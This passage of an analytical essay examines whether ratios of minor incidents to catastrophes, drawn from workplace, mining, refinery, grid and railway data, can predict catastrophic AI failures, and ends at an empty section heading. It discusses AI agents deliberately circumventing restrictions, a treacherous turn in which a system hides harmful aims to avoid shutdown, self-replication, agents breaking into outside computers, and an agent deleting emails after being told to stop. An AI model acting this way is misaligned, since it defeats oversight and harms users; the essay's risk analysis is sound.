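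The best evidence for a stable ratio comes from the Netherlands. *Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009* (Bellamy, Manuel and Oh, 2014) covers every accident in the Labour Inspectorate's files that caused a death, a permanent injury or a hospital admission. These 23,030 accidents had 23,799 victims, 909 of whom died, which is about 26 victims per death. The ratio varied from year to year, but by no more than chance would produce with about 76 deaths a year. It averaged 24.5 in the first six years and 28.3 in the last six, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. A small upward drift is likely, but it is far smaller than the fourteenfold rise in the nuclear estimates.

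The hazards behind these accidents changed far more than the ratio did. On the fitted trend lines, victims of contact with moving machine parts fell from about 540 a year to 310, while people trapped between objects rose from about 50 to 110. Nine of the 36 hazard types accounted for almost the whole decline. Victims of accidents involving a failure to provide a barrier, such as a machine guard, fell from 1,053 in 1998 to 604 in 2009, while failure to use an available barrier stayed at around 1,240 victims a year. These shifts could have moved the ratio in either direction, and they may have partly cancelled out. Bellamy and colleagues could not trace the improvements to any particular regulation or programme, so it is hard to say whether the balance would last.

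The evidence for this stability also covers only the top of the pyramid. *Occupational accidents*, from the Dutch public health institute RIVM, counts 230,000 workers with an accident each year and 80 to 90 deaths, or between 2,600 and 2,900 accidents per death. Serious accidents make up about 1% of the total, and Bellamy and colleagues write that it is unknown how this 1% relates to the other 99%. RIVM (2012) also assumes that the inspectorate hears of every death but not of every serious injury, so the true number of victims per death is higher than 26.

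Changing the definition of an accident can alter the ratio as much as a change in safety can. Liantis, a Belgian occupational health service, compares two official figures for non-fatal accidents in Belgium in 2021. Eurostat, which counts only absences of at least four days and excludes commuting, gives 1,497 per 100,000 workers. The International Labour Organization gives 2,314, about 55% more. Dividing each figure by the same number of deaths would give two different ratios for the same country and year.

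A small country has so few workplace deaths that its ratio can also jump by chance. Statistics Finland's *Wage and salary earners' accidents at work* reports that the death rate rose by a third in 2010, from 1.2 to 1.6 per 100,000 employees. There were 33 deaths that year and about 25 the year before, a difference that chance could easily produce. If minor accidents held steady, the apparent R would still have dropped by a quarter. To detect a real fall of that size reliably, an analyst would need roughly 200 deaths before the change and 200 after it, or about six years of Finnish data for each period.

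### Do minor incidents predict deaths? Evidence from US mines

National ratios can't answer this question because they pool safe and dangerous sites. Yorio and Moore, who worked at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, followed individual mines to see whether those with more incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. They used federal records for 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. Nearly three quarters were sand, gravel or stone operations, and about a fifth were coal mines.

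US law requires mines to report injuries and a list of dangerous events that may hurt nobody, such as roof falls, gas ignitions and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. Yorio and Moore sorted these reports into four tiers below death:

- permanently disabling injuries
- injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays ("days-lost injuries")
- other injuries that needed more than first aid ("reportable injuries")
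- reportable events without injury, which they treat as near misses

A mine-year is one mine operating for one year, and 668 mine-years had at least one death. The mines were active for nearly eight years each on average, so these were about 0.3% of all mine-years. Yorio and Moore recorded only whether a mine had a death in a given year, so a disaster that killed many people counted the same as an accident that killed one.

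They then fitted a logistic model, which relates the odds of an event to one or more predictors. For a single tier of incidents it has the form

log odds of a death at mine *i* in year *t* = B₀ + B₁ × (incidents at mine *i* in year *t* − 1)

Each extra incident multiplies the odds of a death by e^B₁, the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means that the number of incidents doesn't help predict deaths, and 2 means that each extra incident doubles the odds. Yorio and Moore first fitted a separate model for each tier. They then put all four tiers into one model, along with the hours worked at the mine in the year of the possible death, because a larger workforce has more incidents of every kind, including deaths.

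| Incidents in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio, tier alone (95% interval) | Odds ratio, with other tiers and hours (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 (4.84–9.09) | 1.37 (1.05–1.82) |
| Days-lost injury | 99,643 | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) | 1.01 (0.99–1.02) |
| Reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 (1.12–1.26) | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) |
| Event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 (1.04–1.12) | 1.02 (1.01–1.03) |

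Each tier of incident predicted deaths when considered on its own. A permanently disabling injury raised an average mine's estimated chance of a death in the next year from about 0.3% to 2%. With the controls included, it raised the chance to only about 0.4%, and the two middle tiers, which contain 86% of incidents, no longer significantly predicted deaths.

Mine size explains much of the drop. In the year before a death, mines had about ten times as many days-lost injuries as other mines (5.48 against 0.53), but only about twice as many (3.62 against 1.70) per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Events without injury were still nearly seven times as frequent by this measure (1.21 against 0.18).

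Yorio and Moore suggest that the middle tiers may have lost their effect partly because they rise and fall with hours worked. But they checked the overlap among the four tiers and found it too mild to distort the estimates. A simpler reading is that the number of routine injuries mostly reflects how many people work at a mine, and so adds little information once the hours are known.

These results support using less serious events to predict deaths, but they don't support a fixed ratio between the two. The odds ratios imply that one permanently disabling injury raised the odds of a death as much as about 25 events without injury did, or about 16 when the model includes the controls. Yorio and Moore give 83 instead of 25, apparently by dividing 660% by 8%, but odds ratios multiply, so the comparison has to use their logarithms. If the number depends on which other variables are in the model,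 there is no single ratio for a safety manager to use.

The model's form also rules out strict proportionality. If the ratio were fixed, doubling a mine's incidents would double its risk, whether they rose from 2 to 4 or from 20 to 40. With an odds ratio of 1.08 per incident, the odds rise by 17% in the first case and almost fivefold in the second. Yorio and Moore could therefore show that risk rises with incidents, but not that it rises proportionally. They conclude that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths, but by an unknown proportion.

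Even that conclusion goes beyond their data. They observed that mines with fewer incidents had fewer deaths, but not what happens when a mine sets out to reduce its incidents. If a badly run mine has both more sprains and weaker roof supports, a campaign against sprains would lower its incident count without strengthening the roof. Underreporting, which Yorio and Moore list among their study's limitations, adds to the problem, because a mine can leave a sprained wrist out of its reports much more easily than a death.

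### How severity is divided

The raw counts from the mines don't form a pyramid. For each mine-year with a death, there were 2.4 permanently disabling injuries, 149 days-lost injuries, 71 reportable injuries and 33 events without injury. The bottom tier is smaller than the two above it because the law requires mines to report only certain kinds of near miss. Heinrich's 300 presumably came from a much looser definition of an event without injury.

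The odds ratios have a similar irregularity. Taken alone, a reportable injury was a stronger predictor of a later death than a days-lost injury, which is supposed to be more serious. Yorio and Moore suspected that the categories caused this, since one lost day and six lost months fall into the same tier. They therefore replaced the legal categories with the total number of days that a mine's workers lost or spent on restricted duty in a year.

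This restored the triangle. Compared with mines that lost no days, the odds of a death in the next year were 2.55 times as high for mines that lost 1 to 16 days, 6.30 times for 17 to 100 days, and 17.34 times for more than 100. After they controlled for hours worked, the lowest band was no different from mines that lost no days (odds ratio 0.95), and the odds ratios for the other two bands fell to 1.75 and 2.69. They also tested the average number of days lost per incident. Mines that averaged one to three days were no more likely to have a death than mines that averaged none, and after the control for hours, only an average above ten days made a significant difference.

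This supports ignoring very minor injuries, but the exact cut-offs may be unreliable. Yorio and Moore tried various groupings and reported the ones where the effect changed. Cut-offs chosen this way will fit the data they came from better than other data, and nobody knows whether they would work in a different industry. Total days lost also mixes the severity of injuries with their number, since one broken leg and forty sprains can lead to the same total.

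### Do minor and fatal accidents share causes?

Heinrich believed that workplace accident pyramids generally keep the same proportions. Later evidence conflicts. Yorio and Moore cite Wright and van der Schaaf, who tested the idea on British railways in 2004 and found consistent causes for low- and high-severity events. As support for distinct causes, they cite Saloniemi and Oksanen's *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (1998), which compared death rates with the frequency of non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. Winge and Albrechtsen (2018) found that the mix of accident types in Norwegian construction varied with severity. They explain this by differences in the work, the hazard, and the type and amount of energy involved. For example, a fall from a roof involves much more energy than a trip over a cable.

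The Dutch data suggest a way to reconcile these findings. Falls on level ground and muscle strains make up a larger share of ordinary accidents in the Netherlands than of serious ones. Among the roughly 1,980 serious victims a year, falls on level ground accounted for only 69 and extreme exertion for 7 or 8, while contact with moving machine parts accounted for 425. Bellamy and colleagues propose that minor and serious accidents have the same types of causes within one kind of hazard, but come from different mixes of hazards. A small cut from an unguarded saw may well have the same cause as an amputation by that saw, while a strained back has largely different causes. The studies of shared causes could then disagree because some compared accidents within one hazard and others compared whole industries.

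The mines fit this explanation. About three quarters of the events without injury (16,445 of 22,140) were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or working face. Yorio and Moore point out that these could easily have killed someone under different circumstances. They speculate that this is why events without injury predicted deaths when the much more numerous routine injuries did not.

### Texas City

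The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 is the standard example of a hazard that the injury count did not reflect. During a start-up, operators overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosion killed 15 workers and injured about 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP had relied on the site's low personal injury rate, which did not accurately reflect the risk of fires and explosions. A personal injury rate mostly counts slips, cuts and strains. Gloves, handrails and careful lifting reduce these injuries but don't affect the liquid level in a tower. A refinery's injury rate can therefore improve for years while the chance of an explosion stays the same or rises.

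The refinery did have relevant precursors. The same vent system had released flammable material several times in the preceding decade, and the liquid level had risen too high in most earlier start-ups of the tower. Few or none of these events hurt anyone, so they had little or no effect on the injury rate.

Counting only the relevant precursors solves this problem but leaves much less data. *The use of the STORYBUILDER database* (Bellamy, 2018) gives figures for 312 Dutch accidents with hazardous substances. Two thirds had no victims, and 3 were fatal, killing 5 people in total. That is about 100 accidents per fatal accident, but with only three fatal ones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36 to 500. None of the three came close to the 15 deaths at Texas City, so any ratio for disasters of that scale would still be an extrapolation.

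## Why might the ratio change, or hold, as AI becomes more capable?

To extrapolate from small accidents to disasters, analysts need a rule for how quickly events become rarer as they become more severe. A common choice is a power law, in which the number of events at least as severe as *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. If a catastrophe is 10,000 times as severe as a minor incident, then

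R = 10,000^α = 10^(4α)

If the tail exponent (α) falls from 1.2 to 1.0, R falls from about 63,000 to 10,000, so catastrophes become about 6.3 times as frequent per minor event. Developers would have to eliminate 84% of minor events to offset this small change in α.

Greater capability could lower R in several ways. Most have precedents in other technologies, but nobody knows how large the effects are for AI. Other changes, including stronger barriers after incidents and the use of AI for defence, could keep R steady or raise it. These measures are more likely to work against familiar failures than new ones, so R may well rise for some paths to catastrophe and fall for others.

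### More damage per failure

A more capable system usually gets more access, so the same mistake can do more damage. A wrong figure from an assistant that drafts letters wastes somebody's time, while the same figure from an agent that controls a company's payments could bankrupt the company. The agent may make no more mistakes than the assistant, but each of its mistakes has a higher q.

Railways show that the scale of a system affects how severe its accidents can be. *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) estimates that the risk of death per kilometre in Norway is 5 to 35 times higher for car drivers than for train passengers. But a train carries many people, so its rare accidents can be very severe. Of the 23 fatal train accidents in Norway between 1962 and 2011, 14 killed one person each, while two killed a total of 46 people, more than half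 of all the deaths.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that more capable AI systems create larger risks, partly because a single person with AI help could do harm that used to require a team of experts. The paper shows this claim as a rising curve, which it describes as illustrative, so the curve is part of the argument and not a measurement.

A simple model of multi-step tasks makes the argument more precise. *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) describes how the physicist William Shockley explained the huge differences in output between researchers by treating the chance of completing a piece of work as the product of several factors. In this model, someone 50% better at each of ten subtasks is about 58 times as productive.

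The same arithmetic applies to a harmful plan with ten steps. If a system succeeds at each step 40% of the time, it completes the plan about once in 9,500 attempts. At 60% per step, it completes the plan about once in 165 attempts. A minor harm that needs only one of these steps becomes 1.5 times as frequent, so R falls by a factor of 38. This assumes that the steps are independent and that somebody, or the system itself, is trying to complete all ten. An accidental chain of ten errors instead becomes less likely as the system makes fewer mistakes at each step.

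However, greater reach doesn't always change the measured ratio. Suppose harm follows a power law with an α between 1.0 and 1.2, and every AI failure starts doing ten times as much damage. If minor incidents and catastrophes are each defined by a fixed threshold of harm, both would become 10 to 16 times more frequent. R would stay the same even though the world had become much more dangerous. If an analyst instead counted precursors by kind, such as wrong payments, their number wouldn't change and R would fall by a factor of 10 to 16.

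Companies can also directly limit what a model can affect. If a bank installs a stronger model but keeps the old limit on payments, the model's mistakes can cost no more than before.

### A different mix of failures

A change in the mix of failures can also lower the ratio of minor incidents to catastrophes. Suppose AI agents have 1,000 incidents a year, of which 990 are ordinary errors and 10 are violations, where an agent deliberately gets around a restriction to finish its task. An ordinary error has a one in a million chance of becoming a catastrophe, and a violation one in a thousand. If ordinary errors halve and violations double in the next generation, total incidents fall to 515 a year, but expected catastrophes rise from about 0.011 to 0.020 a year. The ratio falls from about 91,000 to 1 to about 25,000 to 1.

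| | First generation | Next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors (q = 10⁻⁶) | 990 | 495 |
| Purposeful violations (q = 10⁻³) | 10 | 20 |
| Total incidents | 1,000 | 515 |
| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.0110 | 0.0205 |
| Pooled q | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R | 91,000 | 25,000 |

Incidents fall by almost half while expected catastrophes nearly double, so the pooled q, the expected number of catastrophes per incident, rises about 3.6 times. In the first generation, purposeful violations make up only 1% of incidents but account for 91% of the risk, so the total number of incidents is almost unrelated to the risk.

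The recorded mix of British workplace injuries shifted markedly within about five years. With AI, training may remove ordinary errors fastest, because users notice them and developers can easily test for them. A more capable agent is also better at getting around restrictions, and it meets more of them because it works on longer tasks. Both changes would raise the share of violations, but that share could also fall. If wider use doubled the ordinary errors while better training halved the violations, incidents would rise to 1,985 and expected catastrophes would fall by 36%. Finding out which way the mix is moving requires testing successive models.

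Keeping a separate q for each kind of failure is hard because an analyst has to decide from a log whether an agent broke a rule on purpose or misread it, and the same log may fit both explanations. If the analyst classifies 10 of the 20 violations as ordinary errors, the estimate will omit half of the serious risk.

### Fixing small failures but not large ones

Engineers who fix only harmless failures lower the ratio of minor incidents to catastrophes without changing the risk of catastrophe. More worryingly, fixing small failures might make large ones more likely.

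Electricity grids provide the best-known version of this argument. Newman, Carreras and colleagues, in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, simulated a transmission network that engineers kept upgrading. Measures against blackouts could reduce blackouts of all sizes without changing the ratio of large to small ones. In some cases, measures against small blackouts made large ones more frequent. This happens because upgrades create spare capacity that growing demand and commercial pressure then use up, which moves the grid back towards its limits.

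Historical data offer only weak support for the simulation. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) cites a finding by Hines and colleagues that large US blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. This is consistent with the simulation, but it is also what we would see if prevention worked and offset the growth in demand.

Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, dispute self-organised criticality, the underlying theory that a grid drifts towards a state where a small disturbance can cause a collapse of any size, like a sandpile to which someone keeps adding grains. They analysed 19 years of North American blackouts and concluded that the data do not support the sandpile model of the grid. They also note that it is unclear how complete the record is.

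Amalberti (2013), in *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, makes a similar argument about people. As an industry becomes very safe, its procedures become more rigid and its staff get less practice in handling difficult situations. He argues that the few remaining accidents tend to be exceptional and largely caused by the safety system itself.

Elvik and Voll studied accidents on Norwegian railways, where the number per train-kilometre fell by more than 80% between 1962 and 2011. There were 16 fatal train accidents in the first 25 years and 7 in the last 25. Each half included one disaster, which killed 27 people in 1975 and 19 in 2000. The ratio of fatal accidents to disasters therefore fell from 16 to 7, but one disaster in each period is too few to show that the underlying ratio changed. Elvik and Voll also found no statistically significant trend in the average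 number of deaths per fatal accident.

The railways' incident reports suggest the opposite. Reported incidents rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011, and incidents per accident rose to about 500. Elvik and Voll consider three explanations for the increase: hazards became more common, staff became better at catching them, or staff reported more of them. Accidents per reported incident fell sharply until 2007 and then levelled off, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. They also worry that staff who see 500 incidents for every accident may stop treating incidents as warnings.

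The AI counterpart to growing electricity demand is the access companies grant as systems become more reliable. Suppose an agent's error rate falls tenfold, and its operator responds by removing a human approval step that used to stop nine out of ten errors. The chance that any one error leads to catastrophe (q) then rises tenfold, so the overall risk of catastrophe stays the same. Staff who no longer approve actions also lose the practice they would need in an emergency. The operator could avoid this by keeping the approval step and accepting its drawbacks.

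### Harmful aims that stay hidden

An AI system with harmful aims might behave well while it is weak, because misbehaviour would lead its developers to retrain it or shut it down. It would act on those aims only when people could no longer stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. In Grey and Segerie's description, the system appears aligned during training and reveals different priorities once it is capable enough.

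The precursor method would fail here because a system that hides its aims would produce no precursors to count. A long record without incidents would fit a safe system and one waiting to act on its hidden aims equally well.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent. Software in the cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, so good test results were little guide to emissions on the road. But engineers at the company designed the software to do this, whereas Bostrom's argument concerns behaviour that nobody intended.

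A system would have to conceal its aims almost perfectly to leave no trace. If it slipped once in a million runs, ten million runs would produce about ten slips. Earlier systems with similar aims would presumably have been worse at hiding them, which would give developers a chance to notice the problem. The argument that concealment would leave no trace therefore depends on systems becoming good at hiding their aims before they do anything alarming enough for people to recognise. People could also mistake a slip for one of the many ordinary errors that AI systems make.

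### Whether failures become more systematic

A treacherous turn requires a system that pursues the same aim consistently across many situations. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI errors have this kind of consistency. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average behaviour is from the correct answer, and variance measures how much its behaviour varies between attempts. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and a model whose error comes entirely from variance scores 1.

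Hägele and colleagues tested three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs checked with automated tests, and multiple-choice questions about safety. Models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Difficulty explains some of this, since models think longer about hard questions. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were still much more incoherent, even though their accuracy was about the same.

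The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on general knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but about as inconsistent or more so on the hardest ones, where Hägele and colleagues describe the trend as noisy.

In another experiment, small models learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias (consistent error) fell much faster than their variance (inconsistent error), so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

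Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes misbehave unpredictably, causing something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, precursor methods from industry should suit AI better than the treacherous turn suggests, because inconsistent failures will show up in tests and minor incidents. An inconsistent system would also be less likely to complete a harmful plan with ten steps, because it would have to stay on course for all of them.

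However, error-incoherence measures the share of total error that comes from variance, not the number of dangerous failures. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and a large model has an error of 0.10, four fifths of it variance. The large model is more incoherent, but its systematic error is also lower, at 0.02 compared with 0.20. Severe failures could instead increase, and these experiments would not detect it, because a wrong answer to a chemistry question has no severity. Random failures can also be catastrophic if a system has enough access and nobody can reverse its actions.

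The main limitation is that Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers, where they believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. They worry that if developers specify the wrong objective, the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors shrink. A model that reliably maximises the wrong measure of success would then fail in the same way every time. The tested models also date from 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

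### Causes that older systems did not have

Counts of old failures can't include accidents that older systems were incapable of causing. *Sociotechnical attributes of safe and unsafe work systems* describes how the types of industrial accidents changed as workplaces became more complex. Around the Second World War, investigators could often trace a mechanical accident to one broken part, such as a bolt too weak for a boiler's pressure. Understanding the newer types of accidents required different methods.

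The physicist Didier Sornette uses the term "dragon-kings" for extreme events that don't fit the pattern of smaller ones because a different process produces them. Suppose an analyst extrapolates from minor incidents with an α of 1.0 and expects one catastrophe per 10,000 incidents. If a separate runaway process also turns one incident in 1,000 into a catastrophe, the true rate is 11 per 10,000, but the distribution of small incidents would look almost the same with or without that process.

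Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, note that earlier studies found that blackout sizes follow a power law, while more recent ones found that blackouts were either very small or large enough to cover a substantial part of the grid. To reconcile these findings, they studied how the distribution changes with a model's settings, including how much overload it tolerates. If such settings determine the pattern, a grid could have years of small blackouts that reveal little about the next large one.

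An AI agent that copies itself to other computers would have a similar threshold. Grey and Segerie list autonomous replication among the dangerous capabilities that AI systems might develop. Suppose each copy makes 0.9 new copies on average before somebody removes it. The outbreak will die out after about ten copies on average. If a better agent makes 1.1 new copies on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, about 18% of outbreaks will keep growing until something else stops them. A 22% increase in the agent's ability to spread would therefore make sustained outbreaks possible when they weren't before.

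Even this threshold could give some warning. If each copy makes an average of 0.5 new copies, the average outbreak has two copies, and at 0.9 it has ten, so people who tracked outbreak size would see the danger approaching. They would miss it if the rate jumped from 0.5 in one model to 1.1 in its successor. They would also miss it if nobody had thought to look for replication, which is the more basic problem with new causes.

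### Copies that fail together

Companies run many copies of the same AI model, so a single flaw can affect all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, one copy fails per day, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, ten or more copies will fail on the same day about once in ten million days. If a shared flaw makes all the copies fail together, all 1,000 will fail on one day in every 1,000. When harm depends on simultaneous failures, as it might if the copies ran parts of the same payment system, q can rise by several orders of magnitude while the average number of failures stays the same.

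A shared fault in ordinary software has already made many computers fail at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to the security company CrowdStrike's software crashed millions of Windows computers, including some at airlines and hospitals. Nobody could have told from the earlier failure rate of individual computers that so many could fail on the same morning.

The results on bias and variance help explain when copies will fail together. Hägele and colleagues asked o4-mini the same science questions 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias did not change. Ten copies that check each other can therefore correct most random errors, but they will all repeat a systematic one. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent can't reset the world and try again.

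A company could instead use different models to check each other. This helps less if the models make similar errors, and Hägele and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that models make more similar errors as they become larger and more capable.

A flaw shared by every copy of a model is easier to find, because any copy can reveal it, and easier to fix, because one update can correct them all, whereas a manager has to correct each human worker's bad habits separately. Developers may therefore fix flaws that appear often quickly, leaving the ones that appear only under rare conditions. These are the most likely to affect every copy before anyone has seen them.

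### Reasons the ratio could hold or rise

If minor and severe failures have the same causes, reducing one should reduce the other. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* reviews accident research and reports that investigations found similar causes across industries, even when the accidents looked very different. The review covers accidents in complex engineered systems and leaves out occupational ones such as falls from ladders, so it is stronger evidence that large accidents share causes with each other than that small accidents share causes with large ones. The Dutch workplace data suggest that shared causes are most plausible between minor and severe accidents involving the same kind of hazard.

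Minor and catastrophic AI failures could have the same cause. An agent that deletes a test folder and one that deletes a hospital's records may each have confused two similar names. The second mistake does more harm because the agent had access to more valuable data and there was no backup. Fixing the confusion would prevent both failures. If access and backups stayed the same, the chance of such a mistake becoming a disaster would also stay the same, however capable the agent was at other tasks.

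Gradual progress should also provide warnings. An agent that can't complete a ten-step attack may still complete five steps, and people can investigate what it did. But as capability grows, there are fewer of these warnings for each completed attack. At a 40% success rate per step, about 98 attempts get through the first five steps for every one that completes all ten. At 60% there are about 13, and at 80% about 3. Developers can therefore learn most while systems are still fairly weak, if they recognise partial attacks and act on them before the next model arrives. Grey and Segerie are pessimistic about this because they think capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect and outpace safety measures.

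People can also strengthen barriers after an incident, as US reactor operators did after Three Mile Island, when the estimated R rose sharply. AI companies would have reasons to do the same. Trout (2025), who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation.

Trout also gives reasons why companies may do too little to prevent a catastrophe. Each company would bear only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, so each has an incentive to let others pay for prevention. A catastrophe could also cost more than a company is worth, and the company would not pay the excess. By contrast, market pressure gives companies an additional reason to prevent small failures and harm to their own customers. If Trout is right, ordinary commercial incentives will reduce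 minor incidents faster than catastrophes, and the ratio R will fall. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks as one way to correct this.

AI can also strengthen barriers directly. A monitor that stops nine out of ten dangerous actions cuts q, the chance that every barrier fails, by a factor of ten, and it can check every action without tiring, unlike a human supervisor. AI systems can help defenders find and repair software weaknesses before attackers use them. If four independent barriers each fail one time in ten, a more capable attacker who doubles each failure rate raises q sixteenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 625. If defenders then halve each failure rate, q returns to 1 in 10,000.

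The two sides may not improve at the same pace. A hospital can take months to install a software repair, while an attacker needs only one machine that still lacks it. A monitor may also share the weaknesses of the agent it supervises. If it catches 90% of ordinary errors but only half of the actions that the agent wrongly considers safe, it divides q by ten for the ordinary errors but only by two for those actions.

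## What do records of real AI incidents show about minor and severe events?

The known number of serious AI incidents has risen, but public records can't show whether they make up a larger share of all incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely mainly on news stories, while Britain's Loss of Control Observatory collects posts from X. None of these sources measures how much AI is used, such as the number of agent runs, so their data can't be used to calculate incident rates.

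The public learned in summer 2026 that AI agents being tested by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the computers of outside organisations. These are the incidents that most resemble the nuclear regulator's precursors.

### Incidents from the news

Members of the public send reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors turn them into numbered incidents. The numbering had reached 1677 by September 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 counted 101, and the next one counted 108.

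This increase partly reflects what the editors chose to research. Atherton started from fake videos about an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo. Some of the events are also old, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

Each of the 148 incidents counts once, whatever its severity. One is a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI-enabled targeting system. Another is a name-reading program that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona. Incident 1677 concerns air pollution from gas turbines at a data centre, not the behaviour of an AI system.

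MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity scores to the database, rating the harm in each case from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT reports that the number of cases with moderate or high scores for several types of harm has increased every year since 2012, and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. But the database was growing too, so this increase doesn't show that the share of severe cases rose. In one category, toxic and malicious content, MIT reports that "negligible" ratings have become less common each year for seven years. This could reflect a change in news coverage rather than in harm, because once fake images are common, newspapers may stop covering the harmless ones.

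News coverage distorts the ratio of minor to severe incidents. A journalist will probably report a death that involves a chatbot and ignore a deleted folder. If newspapers covered nine in ten such deaths and one in a thousand deleted folders, the number of deleted folders per death in news reports would be 1/900 of the true number.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because language models automate most of it. It listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups over 150,000 articles a day into events. The models then classify about 1,000 AI-related events a day as incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could), or neither. They also summarize each entry and label its severity, using the top three articles.

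A hazard in this sense isn't necessarily a precursor, because nothing has to have happened for it to be listed. The monitor's hazards include a speech by the head of an Australian bank about AI risks and job cuts, and a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse. The number of such entries will grow when people worry more about AI, even if the systems stay the same.

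The monitor can also count the same event more than once. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The OECD entry *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the break-in to 22 July, six days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Another entry, from September, combines the break-in with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. Serious incidents usually stay in the news longer than minor ones, so this rule probably inflates their share of the count.

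Trends in the monitor's total are unreliable too. The OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older cases. Two versions of its page from mid-September 2026 listed totals of about 17,000 and 17,600. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more media attention.

### Incidents from social media

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for incidents that newspapers miss. Their employer, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, runs the Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that an AI system does something its users or developers don't want and hides it. They also count cases with only the unwanted action or only the concealment, since either could be a precursor to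 scheming.

The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. They found 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts about real-world use scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

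In one incident, which accounted for 112 posts, an agent kept deleting emails after its user, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had repeatedly told it to stop. The AI Incident Database also includes this case, but its editors added it at least two months after the event. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the database included only a small fraction of the incidents they found.

The merging left some duplicates. For example, the researchers counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents. They describe two of those posts as later reports of events already on the list, and another as a round-up of failures by several companies' agents.

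False positives could be a bigger problem. To check the scoring, two experts and nine language models scored 52 posts. Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.70. This is a good result, but slightly inflated, because the researchers chose Opus 4.6 for doing best on those same posts. Only 895 of the 183,420 posts, about 0.5%, became credible reports. A test on 52 posts can't detect a false-positive rate as low as 0.2%, but across all the posts that rate would produce about 370 false reports, or about 40% of the 895.

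Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues estimate that incidents grew by about 47% a month. When they controlled for the volume of both kinds of post, growth was roughly 27% a month and still statistically significant.

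More talk about AI therefore doesn't explain the whole increase, but more use of AI agents might. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, came out in November 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released models better suited to agent work during the study. If people ran five times as many agents in March as in October, the rate of incidents per run would have stayed about the same. Users may also have become more likely to post screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate these explanations, because they don't know how many interactions took place.

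### Why the scores do not form a severity pyramid

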